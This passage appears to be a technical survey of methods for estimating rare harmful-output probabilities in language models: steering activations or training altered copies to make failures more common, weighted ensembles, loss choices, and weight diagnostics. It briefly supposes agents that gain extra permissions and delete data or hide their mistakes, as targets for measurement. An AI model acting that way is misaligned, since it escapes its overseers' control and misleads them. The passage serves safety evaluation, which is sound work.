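Wu and Hilton began this line of work in 2024 with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. In their set-up, the model always chooses its most likely next token, so only the input is random. The failure event is the model choosing a particular target token, and the evaluator estimates how often this happens on random inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same set-up for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and describe where the earlier estimators go wrong.

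Some of Wu and Hilton's estimators use importance sampling over inputs. They draw token sequences from a proposal that favours inputs giving the target token a high score, then weight each sequence by its likelihood ratio. These estimates can be unbiased, but for the rarest tokens the search often finds no input that produces the target, and the estimate is zero. The evaluator must also know each input's probability under the base distribution, which is rarely possible for real users' messages.

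Their other approach, quadratic logit decomposition, works on activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token. The evaluator runs n random inputs, rescales the final activations so their components are uncorrelated, and splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. The evaluator then pairs every part with every remainder to make n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of these for which the target token scores highest. With 10,000 inputs there are 100 million pairs, enough to register events far rarer than one in 10,000.

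The pairing assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If a strong push towards the target token occurs only alongside a remainder that favours another token even more, the artificial pairs will include failures that no real input produces. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, this method mainly overestimated the probability of rare events.

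Parulekar and Liu propose *multilevel splitting*, which expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. The evaluator ranks a population of activations by how close the target token is to being the model's most likely output, and discards those below a threshold. The evaluator then copies the survivors and changes the copies at random, keeping them above the threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. If a tenth survive each time, six rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The random changes require a formula for how common each activation is. Parulekar and Liu fit this formula to observed activations, so any error in the fit biases the estimate.

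### Scoring an estimator that may return zero

Squared error can be a misleading way to compare these estimators. If the true rate is 10⁻⁷, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, although zero is much worse for a decision about release. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, ln(p̂/p) + p/p̂ − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the truth. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so they first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not know in practice.

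Parulekar and Liu's loss is

L(p, p̂) = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

Setting α = 0 gives squared error, apart from a factor of one half, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The evaluator chooses α according to which error is worse. When α is about 1.5, the loss is the same for overestimating and underestimating by the same factor. When α is higher, the loss is greater for underestimating.

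The best method depended on α. With roughly symmetric penalties, multilevel splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tended to err upwards. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid underestimates might therefore prefer it, but would first have to show that it also errs upwards on the model being evaluated, since the tested models were tiny and the method doesn't guarantee an overestimate.

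Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure for rare outputs. They repeat the estimate many times, compute |log₁₀(p̂/p)| each time, and report the 95th percentile. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth, and an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. They chose this measure over relative squared error because an underestimate, however bad, adds at most 1 to relative squared error, while an estimate ten times too high adds 81. For one token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, relative squared error showed the largest improvement over plain sampling, although the estimates for that token were the worst of all.

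### Answers from a more failure-prone copy

Angell and colleagues estimate Q(c) for a single question by importance sampling over answers. They alter the model's activations during generation to make harmful answers more common, then weight each harmful answer by the product of its token probability ratios. They leave the original model's parameters unchanged and use the altered copy only as the proposal distribution.

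They tune three settings: the strength of the alteration, the original model's share in each token's probability, and the number of tokens after which the original model takes over completely. Each later token has a ratio of 1, so only the opening of the answer affects the weight. This probably works because the opening words often determine whether a model refuses. To choose the settings, they draw trial answers under random combinations and pick the combination that makes the weighted harmful answers most probable, as in the cross-entropy method.

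With 1,000 answers per question from the altered copy, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain answers. Overall, Angell and colleagues report matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 plain answers would have about a 5% chance of including a failure.

They also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for sycophancy and invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each type of failure. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

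The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because 10,000 plain answers contain only one failure on average when the probability is 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also left out questions for which plain sampling found no failures. Among questions with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵, only about one in ten will show a failure in 10,000 answers and stay in the comparison, and its plain-sampling estimate will be at least ten times too high. A correct weighted estimate would therefore look too low on the questions that remain. Some of their weighted estimates are as small as 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of plain sampling could check.

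### From one question to all questions

A precise estimate for one question is of little use for predicting how often a model will fail on rewordings of it. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT questions. The rewordings were not jailbreak attempts, but many shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the original to 1.4 × 10⁻³ for the worst rewording.

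When Q(c) varies this much, a few inputs can account for most of the overall rate. Suppose a model fails with probability 0.1 on one input in 10,000 and with probability 10⁻⁶ on the rest, so the overall rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. An evaluator who measures Q(c) perfectly on 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing every high-risk input and reporting 10⁻⁶, which is eleven times too low. To correct this, the evaluator needs more inputs, or a proposal that also makes high-risk inputs more common. Sampling more answers per input does not help.

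Angell and colleagues use the estimates for individual questions to forecast the worst question that a model will meet. If F(τ) is the share of questions whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one question in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10%, the chance of meeting at least one such question in a sample of 1,000 is 63%. Jones and colleagues made similar forecasts earlier, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), but sampling took so much compute that they used the probability of one fixed harmful text in place of the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues' method estimates the probability of any harmful answer directly.

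The test of the forecast used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so nearly every original question probably had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar questions, which is easier than forecasting for new topics.

### Learning a change to the weights

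Yang and colleagues also sample from an altered copy, but they alter it by training its weights. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, needs a signal that rises as the failure becomes more likely and is differentiable with respect to the model's weights, but it needs no examples of the failure. In each of 300 rounds, they draw 128 runs from the current copy and adjust it to increase this signal, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty grows if the likelihood-ratio weights become too unequal and shrinks if they are more even than necessary. After training, they freeze the copy and estimate the failure rate from fresh runs.

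Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most events, a particular token appears somewhere in a continuation of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others require three tokens to appear, in a fixed order or in any order, or the text to get a profanity score above a threshold from a simple word-based classifier. They chose these events, none of which is a real safety failure, because they could calculate reliable reference probabilities for them.

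For a single token v, they obtain the reference value by letting the original model write ordinary continuations and adding up, for each one,

Σ p(v | earlier tokens) × 1[v has not appeared yet].

Each term is the probability that v appears for the first time at that step. Every continuation contributes a small positive amount, even if v never appears, and the expected contribution equals the true probability. With 1,024,000 continuations of 50 tokens each, the rarest GPT-2 event at that length had an estimated probability of 3.97 × 10⁻⁹, with a relative standard error of 0.74%. With the same number of 10-token continuations, the rarest Gemma-2 event had an estimated probability of 1.08 × 10⁻⁹, with a relative standard error of 1.32%. Estimating a probability that small by counting appearances would take about 10¹¹ continuations to reach a relative standard error of 10%. This method works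 only for events defined by tokens, so it can be used to test an estimator on those events but can't replace the estimator when a judge has to recognise the failure.

Getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 runs from the trained copy, compared with 92 million plain runs. These figures are for GPT-2 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ and continuations of 50 tokens. Including training computation, the average gain was about 950-fold. It stayed above 800-fold at all three continuation lengths, even when estimates had to be within about a factor of three. With 10-token continuations, the method needed about 1,400 runs on Gemma-2, compared with 350 on GPT-2, but plain sampling on Gemma-2 would still have needed 135 million.

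Training takes as long as about 46,000 plain runs, so it pays off only for rare events. The results for three tokens in a fixed order show where the balance changes:

| Event probability | Plain runs needed | Runs needed from the trained copy | Gain without training | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12 times | 0.017 times |
| 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 113 times | 0.42 times |
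| 3.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 388 times | 1.4 times |
| 5.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020 times | 7.6 times |
| 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |

The number of plain runs in each row is about 3/p, which also gives a 95% chance of observing at least one failure. Accuracy within a factor of ten is therefore a loose requirement, since plain sampling meets it with about as many runs as it takes to make observing a failure likely.

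When the three tokens could appear in any order, the largest gain, counting training, was only 11-fold because the copy had to cover every order. The profanity events come closest to a realistic failure. At the highest threshold tested, their probabilities were between 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 9 × 10⁻⁵ for 10-token continuations. The trained copy needed 64 runs on GPT-2 and 384 on Gemma-2, while plain sampling needed roughly 35,000 and 47,000. By Yang and colleagues' timings, however, plain sampling would have taken slightly less time than training in both cases.

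The training signal is also easier to find for a token than for most agent failures. When the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, since the failure can't happen without it. They tried a small version of this idea by training a copy to produce one token, then using it for events that also required further tokens. The error grew with each mismatch between the signal and the event.

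### Transition path sampling

Evaluators can also favour failures without building an altered model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* adapts transition path sampling, a technique from statistical physics. It requires a score φ(x) for each complete answer, and aims to sample from the distribution

p_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) p(x) / Z(λ),

where λ sets the strength of the bias and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours high scores.

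No model generates text from p_λ directly, so the evaluator edits an existing answer repeatedly. Each step cuts the answer at a random point and lets the original model write a new ending. If all answers have the same length, the evaluator accepts the new version x′ with probability

min(1, e^(−λ(φ(x′) − φ(x)))),

and otherwise keeps the old one. The model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule because the original model wrote the new ending. After enough steps, the answers follow p_λ.

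To recover the true rate, the evaluator runs this procedure at several values of λ and pools the answers. If a share α_j of them comes from bias λ_j, the weight of each answer is

w(x) = 1 / Σ α_j e^(−λ_j φ(x)) / Z(λ_j),

with the sum in the denominator. This is the usual ratio of the base probability to the average probability under all the proposals, but the base probability p(x) has cancelled. The evaluator doesn't know the constants Z(λ_j) and estimates them from the same answers by solving a set of equations together. This works if answers from neighbouring values of λ overlap in score, so that a chain of small steps connects ordinary answers to very unusual ones. The resulting estimate is consistent but not exactly unbiased in a finite run.

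The paper applies the method to TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. It estimates how often the model writes text that is very hard to read, and how often the text has an unusually high or low probability.

Yang and colleagues tested transition path sampling on five of their token events, using somewhat more computation than their own method. The estimate was 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ for a token with probability 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, and 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ for one with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The three rarer tokens, with probabilities from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, never appeared, so their estimates were zero.

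That result may understate what the method can do. Yang and colleagues used the same values of λ for every event, which made the two more common tokens only about 2 and 6 times as frequent as in ordinary text. A stronger bias might have produced the rarer ones, but it would also make answers more likely to get stuck in one form of the failure.

### Weighted ensembles

Liu and colleagues, in their work on weighted ensemble sampling, also take every token from the original model. They generate many answers side by side, pause at intervals, and shift effort towards the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in failure:

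1. Start N answers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend every answer by a few tokens.
3. Group the unfinished answers into bins by how likely they seem to fail.
4. Give each bin about the same number of places. Fill its places by drawing from the answers in the bin, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the places.
5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

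For example, suppose that 98 of 100 unfinished answers look harmless and two look dangerous. Each bin gets 50 places. The dangerous bin has a total weight of 0.02, so each of its places has a weight of 0.0004, and each place in the harmless bin has a weight of 0.0196. If five of the 50 answers in the dangerous bin end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 0.2%. Without the weights, it would be 5%.

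The redistribution does not bias the estimate. An answer with weight w_i, in a bin with total weight W and n places, gets n × w_i/W places on average. Each place carries weight W/n, so the total weight of the answer's copies averages w_i, its original weight. This holds however the bins are formed, so a poor guess about which answers are dangerous makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

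How well the method works depends on the bins. Liu and colleagues first grouped partial answers by harm score, but the first few words are a poor guide to how a story will end. Their better version groups early text by similarity in the model's activations and later text by harm score. They tested it on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M. For the prompt they report in most detail, the share of toxic stories was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and each estimate used 14,336 samples.

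| Method | Mean estimate ± standard deviation (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 ± 2.00 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 ± 4.79 |
| Importance sampling with the method of Angell and colleagues | 1.67 ± 3.72 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 ± 4.31 |

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo is an earlier method that learns which partial answers are promising and steers generation towards them. Plain sampling with 14,336 answers would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the best weighted ensemble about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling and the other three methods less efficient. Even the best version is typically off by more than the rate itself. The mean is close to the reference value, but that reference comes from about 13 toxic stories among a million and is uncertain by nearly 30%.

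The method of Angell and colleagues had higher variance than plain sampling here, although it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples in their own tests. This comparison used a much smaller model and another team's set-up. Occasional large overestimates inflate the method's variance, but it returned zero in only 11% of runs, compared with an expected 84% or so for plain sampling. An evaluator who wants the right order of magnitude from a single run would probably still prefer it.

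Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT. In the three harm categories they report in most detail, estimates from the version that uses activations differed from the reference rates by 14% to 26%, less than those from either competing method. But the reference rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so 1,024 ordinary answers would contain about 3 to 39 failures.

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test, because their samples are not tailored to one definition. Liu and colleagues generated toxic stories for one harm threshold and reused them for a lower one, under which the true failure rate was more than six times as high. Estimates from the two competing methods were off by about 60%, while those from the ensembles that used activations were within about 2%.

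### Access, run length and conversations

The methods for rare outputs differ in the access they require and in how thoroughly researchers have tested them:

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Estimate | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered activations (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights, token probabilities, examples of the behaviour | Unbiased | Models from 1B parameters to Phi-4; reliable references only above about 10⁻⁴ |
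| Learned weight change (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights, token probabilities, a differentiable signal | Unbiased | 120M and 2.6B parameters; references down to about 10⁻⁹ |
| Transition path sampling (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*) | The ability to continue partial answers, a graded score | Consistent | 8M parameters; Yang and colleagues' test on GPT-2 found no failures below 10⁻⁵ |
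| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | The ability to continue partial answers, a score for unfinished text; activations for the best version | Unbiased | 33M to 8B parameters; references around 10⁻⁵ |

A developer can use any of these methods on its own model. An outside evaluator who receives only text can't compute likelihood-ratio weights, and can use the last two methods only if the service supports continuing an answer from a given point. Even then, the version of weighted ensembles that needs no activations was less efficient than plain sampling in the toxic story test.

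The method used by Angell and colleagues also requires examples of the failure. They need samples of harmful and harmless text to decide how to alter the activations, and harmful answers from trial runs to tune the settings. Such examples are easy to get for refusals, which existing data sets cover well. For a failure nobody has seen, such as an agent hiding its mistakes in a new way, the evaluator would have to write or provoke examples first, and these may not resemble how the model would really fail.

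Run length affects the methods differently. With importance sampling, the product of token ratios tends to give long answers very unequal weights. Yang and colleagues' gain fell only from about 1,750-fold at 10 tokens to 950-fold at 50, but an agent's run can take many thousands of tokens. Weighted ensembles avoid these products, but repeated copying can leave most of the final answers descended from a few early ones, so that they all fail in much the same way. Yang and colleagues saw this with a version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which also copies promising text. On average it was only 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling.

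Reasoning models make the products even longer. When a model writes a chain of reasoning before its answer, Angell and colleagues include the reasoning tokens in the weight, even if the judge reads only the answer, because the altered copy produced both.

They also give a formula for conversations but have not yet tested it. The evaluator draws an opening message from real data, then has the altered copy write the model's turns and a simulated user reply. The weight covers only the model's turns, because the simulated user is unchanged. The estimate is unbiased for conversations with the simulated user but may be biased for real users who behave differently.

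Altering only the model also does little to reveal failures that depend on unusual user behaviour, such as building up to a forbidden request over twenty messages. To make those failures more common, the evaluator would have to alter the simulated user too and include its turns in the importance weight. The same applies to the tools and websites an agent uses, if the failure begins with an unusual response from one of them.

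None of these experiments measured the failure rate of an agent that uses tools, and the models are far smaller than those in current products, partly because checking the estimates takes so much computation. For the single-token events alone, Yang and colleagues' evaluation took about 25 million model computations, each on a batch of 128 texts. A developer could still run a limited test of an estimator on a large model by using it to estimate the probabilities of rare tokens, which the first-appearance formula gives precisely from ordinary runs. An estimator that fails this test is unlikely to do better on harmful behaviour, where the event is harder to define and the training signal is harder to find.

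## Checking whether a weighted estimate can be trusted

An unbiased method gives the right failure rate on average over many evaluations, but an evaluator usually runs only one. With likelihood-ratio weights, that estimate is often too low, because a few heavily weighted failures account for much of the total and are usually missing from the sample.

### Why a single estimate is often too low

In Duffey's two-regime example, policy A fails if the system turns adverse after at most three normal steps. Suppose the proposal raises the per-step chance of turning adverse from 0.02 to 0.9. On average, 9,999 of every 10,000 runs then fail, so the proposal looks excellent.

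| Normal steps before the change | Probability in ordinary use | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0.9 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.0196 | 0.09 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.0192 | 0.009 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.0188 | 0.0009 | 20.9 |

The four kinds of failure are almost equally common in ordinary use, but under the proposal distribution each is a tenth as common as the one before. The weights correct for this on average, but the estimate's variance is about six times that of plain sampling.

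An evaluation of 100 runs has a 91% chance of containing no failure that follows exactly three normal steps. Those failures account for 0.0188 of the true rate of 0.0776, so without them the estimate averages 0.059. In the other 9% of evaluations, the estimate averages about 0.28, because a single such failure adds 0.21. The estimate is correct on average over all evaluations, but it is too low in about 74% of them.

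*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) explains that if the runs almost never enter some part of the failure region, the estimate behaves like an estimate of the probability of the remaining part. It can be a precise estimate of that smaller probability and still be far below the failure rate.

The shortfall can be much larger than in Duffey's example. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a system with one normally distributed input, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails if the input is above γ or below −kγ, and the proposal moves the mean to γ. For example, if the system fails above 4 or below −3, the estimate settles near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of an input above 4. The true failure rate is 1.4 × 10⁻³, about 44 times as high, because inputs below −3 are much more common than inputs above 4.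 But an evaluator who draws from the proposal would need nearly 800 billion runs on average to see one input below −3.

Arief and colleagues prove that in such cases the true relative error grows exponentially with γ, while the relative error the evaluator computes from the runs very probably grows only polynomially. In their two-dimensional example, where the failure region has two separate parts, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one part. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although the reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A mixture of two normal distributions did well.

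### How many runs a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, relate the number of runs to the mismatch between the proposal q and the ideal proposal q*, which produces failures only, in their true proportions. Let

L = E_P[ln(q*(x)/q(x)) | F],

the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the cross-entropy method minimises. If the log-ratio ln(q*/q) varies little from one failure to another, the number of runs needed for an estimate close to the true rate in relative terms is roughly e^L.

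More precisely, with e^(L+t) runs, the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√(P(ln(q*/q) > L + t/2 | F)).

With only e^(L−t) runs, the probability that the estimate reaches even a fraction 1 − δ of the true rate is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(ln(q*/q) ≤ L − t/2 | F)/(1 − δ).

For plain sampling, q*/q is 1/p on every failure, so e^L is 1/p, the average wait for one failure.

The theorem describes a threshold for the number of runs, but it is a poor guide to the exact number needed. Getting the term e^(−t/4) down to 10% takes 10,000 times e^L runs because, as *Beyond exponential tilting* notes, this part of the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of runs. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds for practical use.

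The threshold is also misleading when the log-ratio varies widely. For policy A, e^L is about 8 with the 0.9 proposal and 13 with plain sampling, which wrongly suggests that the proposal is better. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give a sharper condition for problems in which failures become ever rarer. The estimate approaches the true rate, in relative terms, if and only if

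q*(x) / (n q(x)) → 0

for failures x drawn in their true proportions, in the sense that values noticeably above zero become vanishingly unlikely.

Since q*(x)/q(x) equals w(x)/p, the quantity in this condition is how much one run of x would add to the estimate, as a multiple of the true rate. No failure that makes up a real share of the risk should be able to move the estimate much by itself. Failures after three normal steps make up 24% of policy A's failures, and their q*/q is 269 with the 0.9 proposal, so the evaluator needs many times 269 runs. The ratio is 13 with plain sampling and at most 2.4 with the milder proposal of 0.2. The condition is a limiting result and doesn't give the number of runs needed for one evaluation, but it ranks the three methods correctly.

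Evaluators can rarely compute L or q*, since both depend on the failures they are trying to measure, so they have to rely on diagnostics calculated from the runs.

### Standard error, effective sample size and largest weight

The usual diagnostic is the standard error, which the evaluator estimates from the spread of the weighted results. Another is the *effective sample size*,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

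with both sums over the failing runs. It equals the number of failing runs if they all have the same weight, and falls towards 1 if a single run dominates. The evaluator can also look at the largest weight as a share of the total. The following table gives typical results for policy A with 100 runs from the 0.9 proposal:

| Most heavily weighted failure among the runs | Chance | Estimate | Estimated standard error | Effective sample size | Share of largest weight |
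|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one normal step | 37% | 0.040 | 0.006 | 34 | 5% |
| After two normal steps | 54% | 0.061 | 0.022 | 7 | 35% |
| After three normal steps | 9% | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.6 | 78% |

The true standard error is 0.066, and the effective sample size computed from the exact probabilities is 1.4. But more than a third of evaluations look like the top row, where the sample is least complete and the diagnostics are most reassuring. In that row, the estimate is about half the true rate and more than six estimated standard errors below it.

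The effective sample size of the failing runs, n_eff, gives no information beyond the standard error, because the square of the estimated relative standard error is almost exactly 1/n_eff − 1/n. Many programs compute the effective sample size from all runs, which can give a misleadingly low figure and lead an evaluator to reject a good proposal. With 1,000 runs from the good proposal of 0.2, the failing runs have an effective sample size of about 560, but all runs together have only about 26, because a few safe runs have very large weights. The figure for all runs is the relevant one when the weights are self-normalised.

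Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small estimated variance is not a valid test of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a number of runs by which the estimated variance has very probably fallen below it, and this number is the same however badly the proposal fits. The number is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle but not when it matters in practice. They also ran a simulation in which each run was 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, to estimate a total probability known to be 1. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even where the actual error was much larger.

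They propose averaging the largest weight's share over many repeated batches and accepting the sample size only if this average is below a limit such as 1%. In the coin example, with 500 batches at each sample size, the average correctly showed that small samples were not enough. The check also works well for policy A. With 100 runs from the 0.9 proposal, the average share is about 26%, and even the top row of the table is above the limit.

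But Chatterjee and Diaconis also give an example in which their diagnostic fails. In terms of failures, suppose the proposal draws each of a million failing scenarios equally often, but in ordinary use one of them accounts for half the failure rate and the others split the rest equally. With 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance of missing that one scenario. If it is missed, all the observed weights are equal, so the largest is 0.01% of the total, the effective sample size is 10,000 and the estimated standard error is zero, even though the estimate is half the true rate.

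Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in a small artificial experiment. Their proposal concentrated on one side of the failure region and rarely produced failures on the other. They drew many batches from it and estimated χ² from each, where χ² is the mismatch that determines how much unequal weights add to the variance. Most batches contained no failures from the other side, so their estimates of χ² were far too low. The same problem occurs with Policy A. Its χ² is about 72 with the 0.9 proposal, but an evaluator whose runs match the top row of the table would calculate about 2.

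A different measure, the average of ln(q_F(x)/q*(x)) over failures from the proposal, was close to its true value in most batches. Here q_F is the proposal restricted to failures. Yang and colleagues use this result to motivate the penalty they apply when training a proposal. The measure is stable because it depends mainly on failures that the proposal produces often, so it barely reflects those the proposal rarely or never produces. Yang and colleagues warn that neither this measure nor the observed weights can show that a proposal covers failures that have not appeared.

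### Comparing with other runs

An evaluator can split the runs into independent batches and compare the estimates. With ten batches of 100 runs for policy A, there is a 59% chance that at least one batch contains a failure after three normal steps. That batch's estimate will be around 0.27, while most of the others will be between 0.03 and 0.09. Discarding the high batch as an outlier would remove the only failure of this kind from the data. Taking the median of the batches has a similar effect, since the median estimate from 100 runs is only about 0.059. The evaluator should keep the plain average and make more runs. Agreement between batches is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because a kind of failure may be absent from all 1,000 runs.

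A second proposal, built differently, can reveal failures that the first one rarely samples. For policy A, 100 runs from the 0.2 proposal typically give 0.078 ± 0.007, which is clearly inconsistent with the 0.040 ± 0.006 from the 0.9 proposal. The evaluator can then calculate the weight that each failing run from one proposal would have had under the other. Of the 100 runs from the 0.2 proposal, about ten fail after three normal steps. Each would have had a weight of 20.9 under the 0.9 proposal, so a single one would have added 0.21 to an estimate of 0.040. Failures recorded in real use can serve the same purpose if the evaluator can compute their probabilities.

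If two weighted estimates disagree, the higher one is usually more trustworthy. A weighted estimate is never negative and its average is the true rate, so the probability that it is at least ten times too high is at most 10%. There is no similar limit on how often it can be ten times too low. Arief and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a simulation of a car following a human driver, whose 15 accelerations were random. No plain run crashed. Multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave stable estimates, but a mixture of 64 normal distributions and a modified version of Arief and colleagues' own method gave higher ones. They concluded that the two lower estimates were too low. Their main method aims for a bound on the failure rate that holds even when the learned failure region is inaccurate.

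Comparing estimates from different proposals works as a check only if the proposals don't undersample the same failures. If an evaluator fits two proposals to the same set of known failures, or to the same danger score, their estimates may agree closely and both be wrong.

The evaluator can also widen the definition of failure until plain sampling can measure it, then check whether the weighted estimate agrees. O'Kelly and colleagues' driving tests allowed this comparison at several time-to-collision thresholds, and it raised the doubt about their low cross-entropy estimates. Disagreement is informative, though the proposal may be worse for the wider event than for the rare one. Agreement is less reassuring than it seems. For example, near-collisions may come mostly from cars that brake suddenly, while actual crashes come from a sensor fault. The comparison would then test the proposal on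 sudden braking and reveal almost nothing about how well it covers sensor faults.

### Errors of the judge

All these checks take the labels "failed" and "safe" as correct. Suppose that a judge catches a share s of the failures, called its *sensitivity*, and wrongly flags a share α of the safe runs, its *false-positive rate*. The share of runs it flags is

f = sp + α(1 − p).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, and the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, it flags about one run in 1,000. That is about 100 times the true failure rate, and only about one flag in 112 is a real failure.

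Solving for p gives the correction

p = (f − α) / (s − α).

This correction works well for common failures, but for rare ones it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the evaluator believes α is 0.0009 when it is really 0.001, the corrected rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twelve times too high. If the evaluator believes it is 0.0011, the corrected rate is negative. Estimating α precisely enough to get p to within 10% would take more than a billion runs known to be safe, and estimating f would take about as many plain runs. An error in s matters much less. With 100 known failures, the evaluator can estimate s to within about three percentage points, an error that changes p by about 3%.

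The formula also requires that s and α have the same values in the evaluation as in the data used to measure them. A judge tested on ordinary text may make more mistakes on the odd text that an altered model produces. Known failures may be easier to recognise than new ones. If the judge never flags some kind of failure, dividing by its average sensitivity to other kinds won't recover that kind's share of the failure rate.

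Importance weights do not remove false positives. The weighted share of flagged runs is an unbiased estimate of f, the share that the judge would flag in ordinary use, so it also averages about 0.001 here. Under a proposal that favours hazards, most of the excess over the true failure rate comes from rare, heavily weighted safe runs that the judge wrongly flags. A single evaluation may miss these runs and by luck give an estimate closer to the true rate.

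Over-sampling failures makes human review more practical. With 10,000 plain runs, reviewers would see about ten false alarms and probably no failures. If one run in ten fails under the proposal, 10,000 runs contain about 900 correctly flagged failures and 9 false alarms. Reviewers can check all 909 flags, discard the false ones and weight the rest. That leaves only the missed failures to correct for, which requires reviewing some unflagged runs as well.

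Duffey treats judges as fallible components whose outputs are noisy measurements, and warns of drift and blind spots. But the preprint gives no correction formula. The formula above shows that a noisy judge can make a rare failure rate impossible to measure even with perfect sampling.

### Errors of the scenario generator

The weighted estimate is unbiased for the failure rate under the scenario generator, but the generator may not match the real world. If the chance of turning adverse in Duffey's example is really 0.03 instead of 0.02, policy A's failure rate is 0.115, about 47% higher than the reported 0.078. Diagnostics based on the weights cannot detect this error, because the p(x) in every weight comes from the generator.

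Duffey requires evaluators to report how they calibrated the generator and to test how sensitive the results are to its main settings. Importance sampling makes the sensitivity test easy, since the evaluator can reweight the old runs under a new base distribution. With runs from the 0.2 proposal, changing the base probability to 0.03 changes the weight of a failure after k normal steps from 0.1 × 1.225ᵏ to 0.15 × 1.2125ᵏ, and the weighted estimate then averages 0.115. The evaluator still has to check the new weights, because a proposal that covers failures well under one base distribution may cover them poorly under another.

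Reweighting can correct a wrong generator setting, but it can't add scenarios that the generator never produces. Similarly, more runs can't reveal a missing stratum. If the missing scenarios make up one in 100,000 real trips, an evaluator who calibrates the generator against ordinary traffic would need about 300,000 trips for a 95% chance of including at least one.

When calibration is weak, Duffey recommends reading the results as "bounds under stated assumptions". This is too generous, because an inaccurate generator can make the estimate too high or too low. The evaluator can call the result a bound only after showing whether each inaccuracy raises or lowers the estimated failure rate.

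### Policies that recognise a test

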